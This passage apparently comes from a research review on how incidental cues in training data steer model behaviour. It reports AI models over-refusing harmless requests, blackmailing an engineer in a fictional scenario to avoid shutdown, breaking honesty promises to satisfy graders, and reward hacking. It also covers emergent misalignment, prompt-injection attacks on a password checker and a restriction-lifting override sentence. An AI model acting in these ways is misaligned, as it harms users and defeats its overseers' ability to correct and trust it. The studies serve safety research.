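With no demonstrations, guidance helped in only one of the four tasks, and the other three stayed at zero. Two demonstrations without guidance did about as well as one with it. An engineer who can record even a couple of conflict cases should do that before trying anything more elaborate. Lian and colleagues themselves call collecting ambiguous scenes the fundamental long-term solution.

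If no new data can be recorded, the choice of method depends on H(l|v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. The classifier test on first frames estimates this quantity. If it is well above zero, retraining with a staged method such as APT is reasonable, because the data can correct a policy that neglects the instruction. If it is close to zero, any success will depend on what the network learned in pretraining, so a better pretrained model may help more than a new loss.

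When retraining is also impossible, guidance is the remaining option. The engineer should first check that removing the instruction changes the policy's actions, since guidance can only enlarge an existing difference. In the real-robot tests, guidance increased the computing time for each batch of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the version with a second model nearly doubled the memory needed.

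Whichever method the engineer uses, the finished policy needs testing with both changed instructions and moved objects. LangForce's results on LIBERO show that a policy can do better on one test and worse on the other.

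## Language models: when formatting, topic or position decides the behaviour

Developers want the meaning of a request to determine whether a language model writes code, refuses, or corrects the user. But the model receives that cue as text, mixed in with everything else in the prompt. The training prompts for any one of these behaviours also tend to share vocabulary, layout and topics, and a model can rely on those cues instead.

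The correlation comes from how developers assemble the data. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using many smaller datasets that different people built for different purposes, such as coding, mathematics or refusing harmful requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these datasets chunks in *Chunky Post-Training*. Each chunk has its own style, so the style of a prompt often reveals which chunk it came from, and therefore which behaviour goes with it. The pooled robot recordings in Open X-Embodiment have the same structure, with each laboratory's recordings corresponding to a chunk.

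Post-training data also tend to leave open where a behaviour should stop. As Murray and colleagues point out, a dataset shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely covers all the cases where it shouldn't. A refusal dataset, for example, may contain no harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

Their main example is Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with all its post-training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. When a question about language uses elaborate words like this, Tülu 3 sometimes answers with unrequested code.

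Even an instruction that seems to work through its meaning may work partly through associations in the training data. As an initial example, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes replacing the phrase "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in training.

### A model that rejects correct sums

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, replies that this is incorrect and the correct answer is 5+8=13. The reply contains the right sum, so something about the question, rather than a failure at arithmetic, makes the model contradict the user. Murray and colleagues tried dozens of rewordings of a similar question, 20 times each.

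| Question | How often Haiku answered "no" |
|---|---|
| 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is 2+5.0=7? | 5% |
| Is 2.0+5=7? | 100% |

No simple trigger explains these results. "Is it true that" and "Is it correct that" mean the same thing here, but Haiku always accepted the sum with one and always rejected it with the other. An engineer who tested only the first wording would conclude that Haiku can check sums. The numbers also matter, since Haiku rejected most small sums but accepted some in which the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other. Murray and colleagues don't trace this failure to Claude's training data, so we can only guess at its cause.

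### Searching for cues with SURF

Engineers can't try every wording by hand, so Murray and colleagues wrote a program, SURF, that searches for prompts that set off a behaviour in the wrong place. It needs only the model's answers, which means that outsiders can use it on commercial models. A search goes as follows:

1. The engineer describes a failure in words, such as contradicting a user who is right.
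2. The program draws up to five features from a long list, such as "restricts the response format" or "is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. Each round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test answers, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure that a user would find unwarranted.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts. In the next round, it draws each feature in proportion to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.

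Suppose the program has kept three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 30. If the first two require a yes-or-no answer and the third is about history, the yes-or-no feature gets a weight of 170 and the history feature gets 30. The next round therefore contains many more yes-or-no questions. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 such searches in parallel, because each tends to settle on a different kind of prompt.

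The searches looked for five behaviours in the wrong context: writing unnecessary code, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using mathematics where it isn't relevant, wrongly contradicting the user, and refusing harmless requests. For each search, the table gives the share of 75 prompts that produced the failure.

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
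|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Analysis | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Contradiction | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

SURF looks for the worst prompts it can find, so these figures don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. A figure of 100% means SURF easily found 75 harmless requests that the model refused. Low figures are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 scored 0% for unnecessary code, yet the paper shows it writing a Python program in reply to a few sentences about what to do in different weather. The list of features came from Tülu 3's training prompts, so the search could also miss a cue that matters only in another company's data.

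The failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times, and sampled 100 answers to every version. In most of these tests, the models still failed tens of percent of the time on average, only slightly less often than with the original wording.

### Tracing a cue to the data

A second program, TURF, looks for the source of a failure in the training data. It takes the faulty part of the answer, such as the unrequested code, and finds the 1,000 closest matches among short descriptions of the training answers. It then counts how many of the corresponding training prompts share each feature of the failing prompt. The feature with the highest count is the likely trigger. For the unrequested code, this was highly formal vocabulary, which appeared in 831 of the 1,000 prompts.

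The count doesn't adjust for how common a feature is in the training data. A feature that half of all training prompts share would reach about 500 by chance, and could outscore a rarer feature that causes the behaviour. Rare causes also get low counts. Tülu 3 sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models, and TURF linked this to questions about who created a model, with a count of only 212. Only 220 of the 940,000 training prompts are about Tülu 3's identity.

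Researchers can test a suspected cue by adding it to prompts where it should make no difference. The questions in one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the answers use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another mathematics dataset, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

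Another test put 1,500 logic questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, whose answers are often a single word. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different post-training, showed little change on the same questions, so it is unlikely that the new layout simply made them harder to understand.

### Removing examples and adding others

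The strongest evidence about causes comes from retraining. Tülu 3's training data include about 11,000 prompts that teach it to challenge mistaken users. In about 250 of these, the user asks when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct answer is that he didn't. After training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did.

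The intended cue is whether the claim in the question is true, and the incidental cue is the form of the question. These 250 examples don't separate the two, because they all contain false claims. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples and of questions in the same form about true inventions. Removing false-claim examples and adding true ones each made the models deny fewer true facts. The models still rejected over 90% of false claims in all cases, so they kept the behaviour that the data was meant to teach.

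Removing the whole dataset of 11,000 prompts but keeping the invention questions also reduced wrong denials. The cue's effect therefore depended partly on other data that made the model more inclined to contradict people. An engineer who inspected only the 250 invention questions would have missed this part of the cause.

Filtering out examples of an unwanted behaviour doesn't always prevent it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a model from writing questionable fan fiction by removing preference pairs (a better answer and a worse one) that contained telltale text patterns. Training on the remaining pairs still made the behaviour somewhat more common. The paper suggests that ordinary fan fiction in those pairs may have also strengthened the questionable kind, since the two are correlated. The model's earlier training data also contained many more such examples.

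Later training and larger models don't reliably remove these cues either. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 first on example answers, then on preferences, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Murray and colleagues found that the later stages strengthened some cues and weakened others, in no clear pattern, but didn't eliminate them. The made-up algebra output persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The same cues affected versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, though they affected the smallest most consistently.

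Extra text in the prompt often weakens a cue. When Murray and colleagues put earlier exchanges before the invention questions, Tülu 3 denied fewer true facts, even when those exchanges consisted of denials. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, which describe how Claude should behave, greatly reduced the failures that SURF found in Claude models. Testing on bare questions can therefore overstate the problem for a product that always has a long system prompt, but shortening that prompt later may bring the failures back.

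### When the cue is who wrote the text

A chat model reads one long sequence of text, with special markers showing where each role's part begins. The system text holds the developer's instructions, and the user text can come from anyone. In an application where the model should treat user text only as material to work on, the role marker is the intended cue for which text to obey.

Developers often teach models to treat text according to its role by using examples in which the user text contains hostile instructions that the model should ignore. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, argue that ignoring these instructions in tests doesn't show that a model uses roles, because hostile instructions appear only in user text in both training and testing. The model may just have learned to recognize suspicious wording.

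GPT-3.5 was trained on data of this kind and then given a sentence telling it to set aside its restrictions. The model should ignore this sentence in the user text, but in the system text it is a legitimate instruction from the developer. After the training, the model refused the subsequent request 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user text and 99.2% of the time when it was in the system text. Before the training, the figures were 100% and 74%. The training therefore made the model less sensitive to the difference between the user and system roles.

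Wang and colleagues then built a training set without hostile text. It had about 2,300 examples and 50 system instructions, and each user text could be read either as material to process or as a request to answer. In one example, the system instruction is to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user text is "What if humans could live forever?" The right answer is "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality.

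They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these examples and tested it as a password checker. The attacks came from two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust, in which players try to trick such a system. The table shows how often the model withstood the attacks. Its last two columns describe two separate attempts at improvement.

| Attacks | Before training | Trained on the first dataset | With swapped examples added | First dataset, with a gap in position numbers |
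|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

After training on the first dataset, the model still obeyed some simple requests in the user text, such as checking grammar. Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the system text during training, which suggested that the model was choosing which text to obey by the type of task. Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping the contents of the system and user texts. The answers should have changed, but they mostly stayed the same.

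The first dataset allowed this shortcut because its 50 task instructions always appeared in the system text. To fix this, Wang and colleagues added examples with the two texts swapped, in which the correct answer still followed the system text. The model became more resistant to all four kinds of attack, especially the TensorTrust attacks.

The repaired model had another shortcut. Many real system prompts begin with general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the task. When Wang and colleagues put such remarks before the main instruction, the model often obeyed the user text instead. In a simplified test, its accuracy dropped from 100% to below 50%. Placing the same remarks after the main instruction did much less harm.

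The remarks could have mattered because of their meaning or because they moved the main instruction further from the start. To find out which, Wang and colleagues inserted blank text instead. In another test, they kept the text the same and changed only the position numbers, which mark where each piece of text stands in the sequence. In both tests, the further the main instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. The model had apparently learned to give special authority to whatever came first and to treat all later text alike.

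Training examples with extra opening remarks also reduced this problem, but Wang and colleagues warn that each fix may only expose another shortcut. They instead make the intended cue easier to learn by leaving a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system and user texts. If the system text ends at position 8, for example, a gap of 512 makes the user text begin at 521 instead of 9. Every piece of text then has a position number that indicates its role. Strengthening the role markers had made little difference.

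On the first dataset, the gap was less effective than swapped examples against three of the four kinds of attack, and equally effective against the fourth. Its benefit was clearer when Wang and colleagues combined it with swapped examples. When general remarks came before the main instruction, the combination withstood attacks better than their other methods, including fine-tuning on examples with such remarks. Accuracy on ordinary password checks fell slightly, from 98% to 96–97%. So the gap is a useful addition to better data because it makes the intended cue more salient, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

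### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

A cue can also switch on harmful behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, for instance by lying or giving dangerous advice. This is called emergent misalignment. Several remedies stop the misbehaviour on standard test questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Conditional misalignment* whether these remedies also work when the prompt resembles the harmful training data.

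In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked the model matched pairs of questions unrelated to cooking. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. When the user asked about making a quick buck, the rate was 4.3% if the question specified the maritime industry and 0% if it named no industry.

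They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and tested the models with and without a system prompt that asked for answers as Python text. The table includes this experiment and two others.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code mixed with chat | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
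| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 chat examples | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users request for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The misbehaviour came to depend on a cue because the training data included harmless examples. The model behaves well in all the chat examples, so the mixed data fit the rule "misbehave when the prompt looks like code" but not "misbehave everywhere". Adding more harmless chat only gives more evidence against misbehaving everywhere. GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour with the cue was 25.0% when insecure code made up 90% of the data and still 22.3% when it made up 20%.

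The model learned from its training data to write insecure code when asked for code. But the Python format also brought out misbehaviour on topics unrelated to programming. It had come to select a general way of behaving, much as an instruction selects a robot's task.

Training on harmless examples after the insecure code reduced misbehaviour much more than mixing the two. With 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour with the cue fell to 0.41%, and most of the remaining cases came from two of the eight test questions. An engineer who used only the standard questions would have found almost nothing wrong with either model, although the one trained on the mixture misbehaved about 50 times as often as the other when the cue was present.

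### Training prompts that permit the behaviour

Developers can also change the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. In the last row of the table, every training prompt asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Earlier researchers had found no broad misalignment after this training, and GPT-4.1 behaved well on the standard questions, but it misbehaved when a question included a similar remark about preparing class materials. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect.

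In a related method, inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model with a fixed system prompt that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to that prompt. The developer then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. This creates a cue on purpose, but the developer can't be sure which part of the prompt the model will use as the cue.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 90 examples in which the assistant's answers matched the life of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Models trained on the same examples without this prompt called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with it did so at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the test included the training prompt. Some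 models also took on the persona when the system prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character, because they had learned to respond to the prompt's wording and not its meaning.

The results varied widely between training runs, and a different training prompt produced a much narrower cue. However, a similar problem appeared when GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with a prompt that called the assistant evil. The model also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described it as honest or truth-seeking. A model trained on secure code without the evil prompt did not.

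These remedies still lower the overall rate of misbehaviour, by an amount that depends on how often the cue appears. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations have the code-like format, a misbehaviour rate of 22.3% in those conversations adds about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. In a coding assistant, such prompts could make up most of the traffic.

Training a model on its own answers can further weaken the cue's effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the training answers came from another model, GPT-4.1 later misbehaved 21.6% of the time on unrelated questions under the same system prompt. When the answers were its own, the rate was 11.6%, and similar prompts no longer caused any misbehaviour. A model's own answers under that prompt are already close to what it would do, so training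 presumably has less to change. Using the model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

Including written reasoning helped too. After training on another model's plain answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 misbehaved 18.4% of the time when given the training prompt. The rate was 3.1% when the other model had reasoned before answering and the training data included that reasoning. With the reasoning removed from that data, the rate was 6.3%, so the text of the reasoning can't account for most of the improvement.

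An engineer who doesn't know about the harmful training data would probably not think to ask about fishing trips. Dubiński and colleagues suggest searching for such cues with a tool like SURF. The search would need a suitable list of features, and it could still miss a cue that raises misbehaviour by only a few percent.

### From chat to tasks with tools

For years, safety training consisted mostly of conversations, while developers increasingly used models as agents that read email, run programs and use other tools. The presence of tools can therefore act as an incidental cue. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave chat-based safety training to models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. Misbehaviour fell to zero on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained on some tests with agentic tasks.

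Anthropic's own training data had a similar gap. Nearly all the safety data for the Claude 4 models was chat without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They conclude that the models mostly fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, which includes stories about AI systems that behave badly. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. The name was apparently one of the cues for good behaviour, though the model often misbehaved with it too.

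They tried several kinds of additional training data for Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the average rate of misbehaviour in three such scenarios. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Additional training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also explaining its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
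| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice chats involved no tools and resembled the test much less than the scenarios did, but training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much scenario data. It also led to better results in an automated audit that covered many other situations. Training on scenarios like the test hardly improved the audit results, so it can make things worse for an engineer by removing the visible sign of a problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

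A model could learn a narrow rule from either kind of data. From the scenarios it could learn "behave well when a story offers a chance to cheat", and from the advice chats "recommend good conduct when a user asks for advice". Kutasov and colleagues think the training on advice chats carried over because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. One of their experiments supports this. They normally had Claude rewrite each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. When they skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so the advice format alone had very little effect. They say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

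In another experiment, the researchers took ordinary chats with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that weren't needed, and made the system prompts more varied. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these prompts reduced misbehaviour in the agentic scenarios slightly faster than training on the original chats did. Adding unneeded tools is an easy way to separate the intended cue, a harmful request, from an incidental one, the presence of tools, because the model is trained to refuse harmful requests whether or not tools are available. Since the system prompts changed at the same time, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tools.

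### How far alignment training carries over

Earlier training can determine how a model generalises from the same fine-tuning data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models, between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, on documents about their intended values. Two models with identical fine-tuning then adopted different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The fine-tuning data must therefore have been consistent with both sets of values. The maze agents' early preferences had a similar influence on what they learned later.

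Kutasov and colleagues also used documents to improve behaviour in contexts that the fine-tuning didn't cover. They trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. None of these documents were aimed at the blackmail scenario, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

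Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide further evidence that fixes can generalise. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, so these results provide little evidence about failures that depend on an unknown cue.

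Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

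The two Anthropic accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues describe the best of many datasets, and several of the others they tried generalised poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's training was based on the newer methods, and it scored 0% on the agentic scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee its safety elsewhere. Even Opus 4.5 answered questions about its values differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think.

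Alignment training can therefore carry over to very different contexts, but developers can't yet predict when it will. They need to keep some test contexts out of training, including some that differ from the training data in format, topic and the presence of tools. Once a developer trains on a test scenario, a good score on it no longer shows how the model behaves in other contexts.

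## When varied training favours pursuing the reward itself

Varied training contexts can keep the background or the wording from setting a system's goal. But in reinforcement learning, a program or model called the grader scores each attempt, and what it rewards is a cue that goes with the intended goal in every context. If the grader scores accurately, "do what the user asks" and "do what will get a high score" lead to the same behaviour throughout training, and adding more tasks doesn't separate them.

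In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn a high reward without doing this, as the maze agent did when it ran to the corner without representing anything about its scoring. A language model can form beliefs about graders because its training text includes descriptions of how developers train and score AI systems.

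Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could hard-code the test answers to make its program pass. If it refrains only because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking. Such a model behaves well while it expects competent grading, but may not when it expects a flawed grader or none.

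### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

A strategy that works in only one training environment gets reinforcement only there, while one that works in every environment gets reinforcement in all of them. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this argument into a toy model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, then

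expected reward = p × success rate with reward-seeking + (1 − p) × success rate without it

The skill gap is the difference between the success rates of reward-seeking attempts and other attempts. Reward-seeking might have an early advantage if, for instance, thinking about what a test checks helps the model pass it. The other attempts rely on local skills, which the model learns separately in each environment. Each kind of attempt improves in proportion to how often the model practises it, and both can eventually reach full reward. Progress in one environment can transfer to others.

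This example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of the model. Reward-seeking attempts succeed 60% of the time throughout training, while other attempts start at 20%, so the initial skill gap is 0.4. Local skills improve at a steady pace and close the gap after 100 units of training time. The tendency to seek reward transfers fully between environments, but local skills don't transfer at all.

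Gradient ascent on the expected reward raises the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(p/(1 − p)), at a rate of p(1 − p) × skill gap in each environment, where p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking. While p is small, this lowers 1/p by about the skill gap per unit of time. The gap averages 0.2 over the 100 units of time in each environment, so each environment lowers 1/p by about 20. If one attempt in 1,000 is reward-seeking at the start, 1/p is 1,000, and reward-seeking needs about 50 environments to dominate.

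| Training environments | Reward-seeking attempts at the start | Reward-seeking attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 99% |

If only one attempt in 10,000 is reward-seeking at the start, the threshold rises to about 500 environments. *Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity. In the paper's simulations, the critical diversity also rises as the initial probability of reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

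The result depends heavily on the skill gap. If both kinds of attempt succeeded equally often from the start and improved equally fast, nothing in the example would push p upward, however many environments there were. The result also depends on the transfer assumptions, because the gap would close sooner if local skills carried over to other environments. Dividing a fixed amount of training among more environments would keep the gap open longer, because the model would get less practice in each.

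The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve the reward-seeking attempts. This is unrealistic, since a model that learns to program better can use that skill whether or not it is seeking reward. *Physics of RL* notes that dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. It describes the toy model's details as provisional and proposes testing them on small language models with known skill gaps.

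*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several reinforcement learning setups.

### How a trait can spread without earning reward

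A trait doesn't have to cause a high score to spread. It can spread because it tends to occur in the same answers as something that does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, T is its average over all the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The step changes T by the covariance between the amount of the trait in an answer and this factor, plus the average change in each answer's trait score. The second term is zero for any trait that can be read off the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering before and after the update.

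Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader, and a training step makes each of those answers 8% more likely. Their share rises from 20% to 21.6%, and the other answers become 2% less likely. The rise equals the covariance between mentioning the grader and the factor by which the step multiplies an answer's probability (0.2 × 1.08 − 0.2 = 0.016). The share rises by this amount whether or not mentioning the grader helped the model find the right answer.

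In an experiment on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Soubki and colleagues rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, supposedly from another person. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across training runs. Although the reward never depended on agreeing with the suggestion, models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

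The run in which suggestions were 50% accurate is the most instructive, because half of its training questions were conflict cases, where following the suggestion earned nothing. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25% and copying the suggestion 50%. A small model that is bad at arithmetic gains a lot by copying at first, and 100 training steps evidently weren't enough to replace that habit with calculation. So even with a large share of conflict cases, a model may not learn the intended rule if the shortcut is much easier to learn.

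The Price equation tracked these changes closely, but it doesn't predict which traits will spread, because calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the training step as well as before it. It is more useful for monitoring, since developers can measure the covariance for any trait they think to score.

For reward-seeking, the covariance between the trait and the reward in one environment is p(1 − p) × skill gap, the same quantity that raises the log-odds in the toy example. Anything that makes reward-seeking attempts more successful increases this quantity, including an unrelated ability. If a model reasons about graders mostly when it is also reasoning carefully, training could reinforce both habits.

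### Following the user also works everywhere

The argument that varied training favours reward-seeking also applies to other things a model can learn. One commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic carries over to many environments. Working out what the user wants does too, since a model that does this well will score highly on coding, mathematics and customer service, as long as the graders are accurate.

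When two rules earn the same reward, training tends to favour the one that is more common at the start. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows why in a simple setting with a few possible actions. Each training step changes an action's log-odds in proportion to how much better than average the action is, multiplied by how often the model takes it. If two actions are equally good and better than average, the more common one is reinforced more, so its lead grows.

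Suppose a model starts out following the user's intent in 2% of its attempts and the grader in 1%. Those attempts always succeed, and the other 97% fail. Under Geodesic's update rule, by the time failures have dropped to about 1%, the model follows the user's intent in 97% of attempts and the grader in 2%. If the two starting shares were swapped, it would end up following the grader in 97% of attempts and the user's intent in 2%. The reward is the same in both cases, so a developer watching only the scores would see no difference.

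Real training uses a limited sample of attempts at each step, so luck affects the result. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, runs that started with two equally likely good actions often came to strongly favour one of them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* says that exploration determines which motivations the reward ever evaluates. Earlier training therefore matters a great deal, including training on the documents about intended values that some developers now use before fine-tuning.

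A head start may not last if what the grader rewards differs from what the user wants during training. Geodesic gives the example of a model that can solve 80% of its tasks properly but can get full reward on all of them by cheating. If cheating is rare at the start, the model first learns to do the tasks properly. With enough further training, it switches to cheating, because cheating gets 0.2 more reward per task on average.

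These disagreements all favour reward-seeking. The grader provides the training signal, so whenever its criteria differ from what the user wants, the attempt that meets the grader's criteria gets the reward. Every flaw that the model can find in a grader therefore gives reward-seeking a small advantage, and following the user's intent never earns more reward because of a flaw than acting on a correct belief about the grader would.

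However, a model that seeks reward by guessing what the grader will reward can guess wrong. OpenAI describes a case in which a model recognizes an alignment test, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following all instructions. In training, this mistake would lose reward. Where requests are clear and graders are accurate, doing what the user asks could be the more reliable strategy.

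Some evidence suggests that intended traits can also spread. In another study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved models' alignment more broadly. This is encouraging, but a reward-seeking model might show the same improvement if it had learned that graders tend to favour such traits.

### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

To tell the two rules apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents, written like ordinary training text, that described the grader's preferences as facts. If the preferences had been in the prompt instead, a capable model might have disbelieved them or treated them as a test.

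Each experiment uses two copies of a model. The documents for one copy describe a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reverse these preferences. Both copies then face a coding task that they can complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. If the first copy breaks the promise more often than the second, the grader's preferences influence the model more than the leadership's do.

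Changing only the model's belief about what the grader prefers would give an ambiguous result. Developers choose the grader, so a model that wants to do what its developers intend could reasonably treat the grader's preferences as evidence of theirs. It would then change its behaviour just as a reward-seeker would. Making the model also believe that the developers prefer the opposite removes this explanation.

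Højmark and colleagues ran the test on two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3. Both came from a single reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each condition had about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
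| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint shows why the comparison needs both copies. Training on either set of documents reduced its promise-breaking to well below the original rate, probably because both sets discuss honesty so much. Someone who had trained only the first copy might have concluded that the model does the opposite of what the grader rewards.

The late checkpoint broke promises at close to its original rate when it believed the grader rewarded completion, so its good behaviour in the other condition seems to have depended largely on its belief about the reward. The model's written reasoning often made this explicit.

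A second set of tests used coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotes, in 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

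Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that others had trained to reward-hack. Reversing the beliefs shifted its behaviour toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

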